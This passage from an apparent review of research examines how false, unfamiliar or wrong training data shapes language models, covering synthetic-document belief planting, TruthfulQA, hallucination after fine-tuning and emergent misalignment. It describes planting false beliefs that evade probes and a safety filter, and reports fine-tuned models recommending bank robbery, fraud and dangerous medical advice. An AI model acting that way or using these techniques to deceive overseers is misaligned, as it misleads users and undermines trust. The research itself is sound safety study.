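Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more than how long the error's rule is. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, using the same table of ten wrong amounts but changing how the program chose among them. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, the correct solution's share of the probability was 43 to 45 per cent. When it depended on the sum of three such digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 48 to 49 per cent. With unpredictable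 errors, it was 55 to 57 per cent. Even in the easiest case, the correct solution was roughly twice as probable as the false one that the rule produced. The share fell below 50 per cent because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, so the drop may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

This suggests that people cleaning data should look for errors with a visible trigger. Software that misreads every price containing a comma would be more worrying than the same number of typing mistakes. But these models were small, and half of their training text about each subject was false. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which have usually been trained on a great deal of true text before a particular falsehood appears in their data.

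### Documents from a false world

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent false claims affect models that already had such knowledge. For each claim, they began with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description gives the claim background, supporting reasons and consequences. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C).

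Another language model then planned, wrote and revised documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents for one claim cost around $80.

They repeated this for 24 false claims of four kinds and tested in three ways how deeply the model had learned each one. They first checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and having another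 model argue against the claim over four turns.

Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A standard probe, trained to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. They also trained a stricter probe on planted claims, both true and false, to find any direction in the activations that separated the two. They ran this test on a smaller Llama model.

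| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold; the strict probe missed all of these |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; the strict probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenges, but the strict probe detected it |
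| Obvious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way under challenge |

The results for the gravity claim were uneven. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false version predicted success fairly well, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation on most tests. The amount of competing true text probably matters too, as with the false medical claims. A cubic law of gravity conflicts with any textbook that works out an orbit, but few texts bear on a golfer's career plans.

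Longer reasoning did not help much. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The rate of false answers barely changed, and the model rarely switched between the false claim and the true one partway through. One trace about cakes included the common advice to bake at 350 °F but still concluded that 450 was right. Written reasoning had removed most of the models' bias about syllogisms, but that task only required checking the form of an argument, whereas here the model was reasoning from false premises.

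In several model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models learned the false claims as well as smaller ones or better. The claims also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the documents were in English.

### Agreement between documents

Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set of documents to find out what made them effective. Some contradicted the description of the false world, some mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as a placeholder where a name should have been. They then had a model revise the set to improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description and stating the claim more directly each improved the results substantially. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

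The original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly artificial, yet training on them still changed its answers. The apparent standing of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference. Next-token training may explain why. If forty thousand documents agree on 450 °F, predicting that number lowers the loss on all of them, whether or not they look like real textbooks. Training on a document that says 350 °F instead makes the model less likely to predict 450 °F.

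With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, varied documents did much better than reworded copies of the original description on practical tasks and indirect consequences, but about the same on direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu used repetitive sentences about capitals, so their results may understate how much false text can affect decisions.

These experiments are close to a worst case. The invented documents made up half of the fine-tuning set, and nothing in the set was included to contradict them. Such concentrated training can also make a model bring up the planted subject where it doesn't belong. This tended to happen when the set had no web pages and the documents didn't start with a marker that was excluded from the loss. For example, after training on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

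*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a related problem. The researchers ran models on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and the differences in activations on the first few tokens were enough to reveal the subject of the training. They suspect a form of overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in ordinary text, which makes their results more credible, but a model that learned a falsehood during pretraining might still represent it differently from one that learned it during fine-tuning.

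### Popular misconceptions

People can make the same error without coordinating. For example, most people who are wrong about what happens when you break a mirror say that you get seven years of bad luck. Misconceptions like this are the naturally occurring counterpart of Krestnikov's false rule, and an influential early test of language models focused on them.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people would answer falsely, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They distinguished two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that it failed to learn something from its training text. GPT-3, for example, had not learned multiplication and gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Better learning should fix such errors. The second is that the training text makes the false answer probable.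 Lin, Hilton and Evans called these answers "imitative falsehoods", and a model that learns the text better should give more of them.

The results seemed to support this. The best model gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access, and larger models generally did worse. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. In another family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on questions worded the same way that did not involve misconceptions, so the form of the questions probably did not cause their worse results.

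The scoring somewhat favoured small models, because an irrelevant or empty answer counted as truthful. Lin and colleagues had also discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score. But truthfulness also declined with size in other model families, and in a multiple-choice version that didn't offer irrelevant answers.

That trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the test's creators, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that the best one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Scores seemed to rise with size even in models that had only been pretrained. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also finds that truthfulness improves with size in the pretrained Qwen2.5 models.

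This counts against the simple idea that a model that imitates text better will repeat more popular errors. One possible explanation is that the web also contains many pages that debunk misconceptions, and a larger model may be better at learning when a question calls for one. Models may also have trained on copies of the test, which have been online since 2021. At the same level of general ability, models with only pretraining score substantially lower than chat models, which the creators take as a sign that later training makes models more inclined to answer truthfully. If so, the misconception may still be in the chat model's weights, but the model has learned not to repeat it.

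Scores on the test also need careful interpretation. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the newer version, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. They built a simple classifier that used only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it identified the true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy. Negative words were the most useful clue, which makes sense because the right answer in a test about misconceptions is often that nothing happens. A model could therefore do fairly well by choosing whatever sounds like a debunking. The researchers then removed the pairs in which surface features most strongly indicated the true answer. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, their classifier did little better than chance.

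*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests more directly whether a model follows what is true or what sounds true. The researchers put obvious examples in the prompt, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and tested the model on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by how true a claim sounded, so more training did not steadily make them better at telling the difference.

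Recent chat models usually recognise a misconception when asked about it directly. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered all ten questions about misconceptions in the physics of MRI scanners and GPT-5.4 answered nine, though ten questions are far too few to rank them. The models are less reliable when the misconception is built into a question about something else. *MedRedFlag* (2026) used real health questions that rested on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88 per cent of its answers but gave advice that went along with it in 73 per cent, which means that many answers did both.

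## Style, format and unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning

Much of the text used in fine-tuning shows a model how to respond, for example by answering the question, staying polite and putting steps in order. A text can show this even if it contains a wrong date. Researchers have found that the facts still matter, but that whether the model already knows them can matter as much as whether they are true.

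### Teaching format with a thousand examples

The best-known statement of the format view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from web forums and how-to articles, and they wrote 200 themselves. Another 150 were creative-writing prompts, with replies such as love poems and short science fiction.

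When people compared LIMA's answers with GPT-4's, they preferred LIMA's or saw no clear difference in 43 per cent of cases. The figure was 65 per cent against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test, training a smaller model on better forum answers raised its helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale. But those answers were selected by votes, length and style, so the result is little evidence about whether training data needs to be accurate.

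In the same year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues, reported that weaker models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers copied its style without gaining its knowledge. This is a problem for preference tests like LIMA's, because a reader who does not check the facts can easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

Later work has found limits to the format view. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B did far better on mathematics word problems and multi-hop questions after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of the task in question than after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples. *EvoLM* (2025) summarises evidence that performance keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, much as it does in pretraining. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the debate and concludes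 that chat models differ from pretrained ones mostly in style, but its own experiments suggest that reasoning involves more than style.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis measurable. Its measure is the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. That length includes any training examples, changed weights or prompts the program contains. Programs of 151 kilobytes, which have little room for new knowledge, were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But getting the best performance from a model with only pretraining typically took megabytes or gigabytes, while models that had also had later training needed far less. The ability to do these tasks seems to be mostly present after pretraining, but hard to access.

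### True facts the model does not know

If fine-tuning taught only format, it would not matter whether a model already knew the answers in its examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using true facts from Wikidata such as a person's birthplace or a company's founder.

They first sorted the questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S model could answer them. They asked the model each question with ten sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. Each fine-tuning run then used 6,142 question-answer pairs, and they tested the model on other facts, so a right answer had to come from pretraining.

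The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on only one kind of fact. "Best point" is the pass through the data when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually between the fifth and tenth. "End" is after 50 passes, when the model had memorised every example. The last column covers only facts that the original model had always answered correctly.

| Model's most probable answer to the training questions, before training | All test questions, best point | All test questions, end | Well-known facts, end |
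|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Never right, but some samples were | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right, nor was any sample | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Although every training answer was true, the model got nearly half of the well-known facts wrong after learning the answers it hadn't known. The most useful facts for training were those it half knew. Training on these seems to have helped it retrieve other half-known facts, which is more than learning a format.

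The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to results from many mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning the unknown half should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. This matches the observed fall with such a set, from 43.0 to 38.8. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were present.

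Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown examples. The researchers also tried keeping those questions and changing the answers to "I don't know". The model then answered 59 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Per hundred questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model that always answered. That would be a good trade for medical questions, but not for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

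### How a model learns to guess

A common explanation for these results is that a model trained to state things it doesn't know learns to answer without knowledge. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reasoned that when a training question is unfamiliar, nothing in the model connects it to its answer. The model can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions are usually like and making a blind guess on that basis. They predicted that it would make the same guess when a user asked something unfamiliar.

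In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The correct options for familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while for unfamiliar ones, half were B and half were C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to splitting its answer between B and C, whatever the correct option was.

The same thing happened with "I don't know". When the researchers used it as the answer to unfamiliar training questions, the model gave it mostly to unfamiliar test questions. When they used it as the answer to the same number of randomly chosen training questions, the model gave it just as often to questions it could have answered.

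In reinforcement learning, the rewards determined whether the model learned to guess or to decline. With four options, two points for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one, a blind guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed when declining also scored minus three, which made guessing the better choice, and it declined when doing so scored zero.

### One answer in two fine-tuning sets

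Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" and its correct answer, Punta Gorda. Toledo is a district of Belize, whose national capital is Belmopan. PaLM 2 had partly learned this fact, since it answered Punta Gorda when given some sets of worked examples and Belmopan when given others.

Suppose the first model gives Punta Gorda a probability of 0.6, while the second gives it 0.001 and gives Belmopan a higher probability. If the name counts as one token, the loss is 0.51 for the first model and 6.91 for the second. The upward push on the right answer is 0.40 in the first model and 0.999 in the second.

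The first model can lower its loss by relying more on a link it already has between the district and the town. The same adjustment may help it with other towns it has partly learned. The second model has no such link, so at first it can only learn what sort of answer the developer wants, perhaps the name of a small town. It will then name small towns for other obscure districts too. After many more passes it stores Punta Gorda itself, but the weights that change may also be ones it uses to answer questions about similar places, including some it previously got right.

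Changing the answer to "I don't know" would suit the second model, but it would train the first to give that reply to a question it can answer correctly. A fact-checker would approve the original example in both training sets, so the developer could not use fact-checking to decide which model should be trained on it.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

Forgetting familiar places is a separate problem from guessing about unfamiliar ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that the forgetting comes mainly from interference between similar names, and that a habit of answering without knowledge does not explain it well.

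They first reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. To find the cause, they trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had seen neither kind before, so training on either should have created a habit of answering without knowledge. With a million new places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points.

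Partial resemblance did partial damage. With 10,000 new places, the drop was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of mixed name, and 10.3 for realistic names. The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which learning a new fact shifts an old one in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two names are. Whether an old fact survives then depends on the ratio

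m / (η √(S/d)),

where m is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, η is the size of the training steps, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old one. The lower the ratio, the likelier the model is to forget. The formula predicts which conditions do more harm, though not how many points each will cost.

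This is strong evidence that resemblance matters, but it does not rule out the habit. A string like Loc_fcfb46ee is also easy to recognize as unusual, so the model could have learned to guess only when it sees one. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model had known, while Kang and colleagues looked mostly at questions it could not answer, so each explanation could well be right about its own kind of error.

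Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the wording of the question also spreads errors. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them and then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions about universities concerned people the model had never seen, its accuracy on the universities of people it knew fell from 44.2 to 17.9 per cent. Results were similar for the other three attributes. The drop took only three passes through the data, so a short training run is not always safe.

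A few new facts did severe damage when they were the only examples of their type. The decline was much more gradual when the training set also included some known facts of that type. A developer who checks only the overall share of unfamiliar facts could therefore miss a problem, such as every question about drug interactions being new to the model.

The researchers also trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people and tested it on altered versions of those questions. Some versions changed the meaning but kept nearly the same words, such as asking whether someone's birth year was even when training had asked whether it was odd. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on these versions, and by 6.7 per cent on versions that kept the meaning but changed most of the words.

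As the model learned new facts, its attention shifted from the person's name to the rest of the question. Limiting how much the attention layers' outputs changed reduced the errors, but attention to names did not always recover, so this shift is probably not the full explanation. Ending training with known facts also helped. When these made up the last 20 per cent of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well.

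Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost the old facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, saw something similar in small models trained on invented biographies. In one setup, recall of the old facts collapsed during fine-tuning, then partly returned while the models were still being trained only on new ones. A slower, permanent decline followed. Removing one direction from each weight update also brought old facts back in a pretrained language model.

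In the experiments on invented people, the known facts and the new ones were both fictional, so the forgetting there cannot have depended on which facts were true.

### Learning the manner without the facts

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a developer can largely separate format from facts during fine-tuning. When they updated only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right form but learned just 1 per cent of the unknown facts. It kept 93 per cent accuracy on well-known facts it had not trained on, compared with 78 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The view that fine-tuning teaches format rather than facts is therefore roughly true when a developer restricts training in this way.

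If the developer does want the model to learn the new facts, a method called self-distillation penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, the model lost 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not reduce the quality of its answers.

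### Training on text the model judges true

If familiarity matters so much, a model's own writing might be better fine-tuning text than an encyclopedia. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms.

They had each model write its own texts and split them into single claims. One filter kept the claims that a checking program found support for in Wikipedia. The other used a probe of the model's activations to keep the claims that the model itself appeared to hold true. Another model joined the remaining claims into paragraphs. The researchers kept the number of claims equal across the training sets, then fine-tuned the models and checked their answers about new subjects. These are the percentages of supported claims for Mistral 7B:

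| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Model's own, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Model's own, judged true by the probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

Training on the text chosen by the probe produced the most accurate answers in all nine combinations of three models and three subjects, although one was practically a tie. This text was less accurate than the other training text, with Wikipedia supporting only 63.5 to 85.6 per cent of its claims.

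Truth still matters. Across the nine combinations, choosing supported claims from the model's own writing instead of random ones raised the score by 7 to 20 points. Switching from the Wikipedia check to the probe then added at most 8 points. In three of the nine, including the medical explanations for both Mistral and Llama 2, Wikipedia was better training text than the model's own unfiltered claims, even though those claims were familiar to the model. Truth and familiarity are also hard to separate. A model is more likely to know the true claims it writes than the false ones, so a filter that removes falsehoods also removes guesses.

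Part of the probe's advantage comes from keeping vague claims. For example, it kept the claim that George Washington "was taught the classics", while only the Wikipedia check kept his birth at Popes Creek Landing. In one answer, a model trained on the probe's selection wrote only that a man "came to prominence", which is hard to get wrong. Unsupported claims can also be true, since a Wikipedia article leaves things out and the checker makes mistakes.

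With short trivia answers, which leave less room to be vague, the Wikipedia check did slightly better than the probe (72.9 against 71.0 per cent for Mistral), though the difference could be due to chance. Training on the correct answers themselves lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3 to 44.2 per cent.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The probe reflected some outside fact-checking as well as the model's own assessment, because Newman and colleagues had trained it on claims about other subjects that the Wikipedia check had already labelled. They also point out that the method needs a model that already has knowledge of the subject. A model without that knowledge would at best learn to decline every question about the subject.

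They did not test a model that firmly holds a particular falsehood, but other results suggest what would happen. When Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in a model, a standard probe mostly classified them as true, so a filter built on such a probe would keep them. Zhu and Kang's reinforcement learning experiment is closer to a test because it rewarded wrong answers that the model already gave often, and the model's accuracy fell.

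In the Toledo example, the second model might write "Belmopan" in its own training text with a probability of 0.7. The loss would be only 0.36, and learning the answer would change little else in the model. "Belmopan" is therefore a better example than the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", by every measure of familiarity, but training on it would make the model more confident in the wrong town.

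## Training a model on answers it holds to be false

Models learned false facts from the planted capitals and medical claims. Training on false answers can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training text never mentions, for example by making it recommend bank robbery to someone who needs money. This effect seems to depend partly on what the model already "believes", meaning its measured preference for one statement over the alternatives.

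### Bad advice and bad behaviour

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports bad behaviour in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the users in the training text asked for flawed code to teach a security course.

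In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) addressed accuracy more directly than work on flawed code, which is harmful but isn't a false statement. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they collected a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each kind. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail.

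Models trained on wrong answers misbehaved whatever subject the answers covered, while models trained on correct answers behaved normally. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones. But the difference may not mean much, because the scoring excluded absurd or satirical replies as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of those.

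Whether a model misbehaved also depended on the share of wrong answers in its training data. In sets of 6,000 examples, a quarter of the answers had to be wrong to cause misbehaviour when the subject was health, and three quarters when it was code. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also caused misbehaviour in the reasoning model o3-mini.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features, one they call a "toxic persona" controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them misbehave less. The feature became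 more active even when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, too few for the behaviour tests to detect any misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on bad advice, and it also strengthens that character's other habits. Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm or fiction, which fits the idea that a model associates wrong answers with the kinds of text where it has seen them.

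The damage seemed easy to undo. In a model trained on flawed code, further training on fewer than 200 examples of correct code reduced misbehaviour to 0.1 per cent, and about as many examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

### Wrong answers that could hurt nobody

Wrong medical advice is both false and dangerous, so training a model on it cannot show which property causes the harm. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tried to remove the danger by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to arithmetic word problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

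The researchers first had a model write wrong answers, then asked it three times to make each one more wrong. Another model rated every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the ratings into five levels. Each level covered at least 1,672 questions. These examples come from a smaller Qwen model that went through the same process. The arithmetic problem asks for 90 per cent of half of 240, which is 108.

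| Level | Where to see the Eiffel Tower | 90% of half of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | 110 |
| 3 | London | 324 |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | 240 |

The ratings reflect both how badly the reasoning fails and how far off the answer is. The level 5 solution gets closer to the correct number than the level 3 solution, but it misreads both quantities in the problem. For trivia, the middle levels are probably less meaningful than the extremes, since London is not obviously a worse answer than Madrid.

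After training, the researchers asked the models the questions from the original work on insecure code and a second set from the UK AI Security Institute, and had other models judge the answers. Training on the mildest errors in mathematics made 4 per cent of answers to the original questions misaligned, compared with over 60 per cent for the worst errors. Misalignment also rose as the errors got worse in the other three subjects, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

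The model mostly kept its general abilities. Its scores on the MMLU knowledge test dropped somewhat after some of the trivia training, and it followed instructions a little less well after some of the cooking training, but neither loss grew steadily as the training answers became more wrong. Damage that left the model unable to answer sensibly would not explain the result.

This is compatible with the finding that wrong reasoning traces can still improve a model's mathematics, because those experiments tested only mathematics, not how the model would treat a person who needed money. Many of the wrong solutions Chandra and colleagues used also contained mostly valid steps, which would put them near the mild end of this scale.

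Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's disbelief in the answers it was trained on. Before training, the model could most easily distinguish the worst answers from the truth. After training, it wrote wrong answers like those it had seen, but it still gave the right answer the highest probability when the researchers presented it with five wrong ones. They call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suspect that it causes the misbehaviour.

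The wrongness scale alone can't establish that. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to believe than one that puts it in Madrid, but it also sounds more like a joke. The model may be learning to imitate a person who gives silly answers on purpose, in which case its disbelief would only indicate how silly the answers are.

### One changed fact, told in two ways

Changing a single fact avoids some of this problem because the answers can sound ordinary. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly held to be true, including Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Germany's legalisation of cannabis, and facts about Pluto and mitochondria. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that did not reveal it, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

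They then had the model write false answers in two ways:

- In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer questions about the subject incorrectly, on the basis of one false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- In the story version, the prompt described a world in which Britain had voted to remain, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

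The researchers deleted these prompts before training, so the model learned only from questions and plain, confident answers. Both versions asserted the same falsehood. As a control, the researchers also trained models on a matched set of true answers, and those models behaved no worse than the original.

To measure what each model believed afterwards, the researchers used a truth probe to score statements and calculated

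surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated statements.

A large positive value means the model still ranks the true fact above the false one internally, even though it now states the false one. A negative value means the false fact ranks higher.

Among the models trained on instructed answers, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 on the original questions and 0.77 on the second set (1 would be a perfect straight line). Pluto showed more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict, and the 0.96 appears to exclude it.

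The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For mitochondria, the two versions tied on the second set of questions. The gap was wide for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, but tiny for some of the political facts. Most of the models trained on stories ended up with scores below zero, so they had come to believe the falsehood.

The version that does least harm to a model's conduct also makes it believe the false fact most deeply. A developer who tested only for bad behaviour would therefore prefer the story, and would get an assistant that behaves well but believes something false about Britain. The instructed version leaves more of the model's true belief intact but makes it behave worse. Slocum and colleagues also found that some methods instil beliefs more deeply than others. Unlike claims taught through their synthetic documents, claims supplied in a prompt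 were abandoned when the model was challenged, and direct edits to a model's weights rarely affected anything beyond the edited statement. Nobody has yet measured how such synthetic documents affect conduct in the tests used to compare the story and instructed versions.

A safety filter would not have helped the developer choose. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most about 2 per cent of each false set it screened, compared with 76 per cent of a set of bad medical advice.

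### Whether disbelief is the cause

The evidence for disbelief is suggestive but not conclusive. Models trained on the story version misbehaved less even when compared with models whose beliefs had survived training to the same degree, so belief cannot be the whole explanation.

The probe results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the single-fact experiment, the models that misbehaved most were those in which the probe still separated true from false. In the wrongness-scale experiment, the probe separated the truth from the trained kind of error less well as the errors got worse, yet the models trained on the worst errors misbehaved most. Only the multiple-choice test showed that those models retained the truth. The two experiments compare different things (facts in one, degrees of error in the other), but proponents of a theory based on inner conflict should specify which measurement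 reveals the conflict.

Wording is another possible cause. A classifier that only counted words could tell instructed answers from story answers 89 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent on a fact it had not seen. Wording and layout can matter a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on questions whose internal representations had been closer to the training data. They take this as evidence against the idea that the model switches to an evil character, because such a character should appear on all kinds of questions.

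Another possible explanation is that a model misbehaves less when the training text gives an innocent reason for the answer. The security course gave one for flawed code, and a world in which Britain stayed in the EU gives one for a false claim about roaming charges. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, with an instruction to answer incorrectly in every example. The model later misbehaved in 11.6 per cent of answers when the prompt included that instruction, but not when it asked for right answers. This explanation and the one based on belief make similar predictions for the 12 facts. An experiment could distinguish them by using a falsehood that the model has a good reason to state but does not believe, such as a line in a play.

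### When a true update looks false

Developers often need to teach a model about something that has changed, though they rarely train it on a false claim such as "Britain stayed in the EU". Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2016. The text includes thousands of pages that describe Britain as a member of the EU, so the model gives a low probability to the statement that Britain is not a member. The loss on that statement is high, just as it was for "Berlin". As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out, such an update looks the same to the model as a false fact.

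Models seem to treat real news as implausible. From a set of 20 facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dropped those the original model did not already hold, all of them events after its training data ended. On those, the probe ranked the true version above the false one less often than chance. Slocum and colleagues noticed that surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, seemed less plausible to their model than invented accounts in which nothing had happened. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked current models whether recent news passages were fabricated, and the models labeled nearly half of the genuine ones as fabricated.

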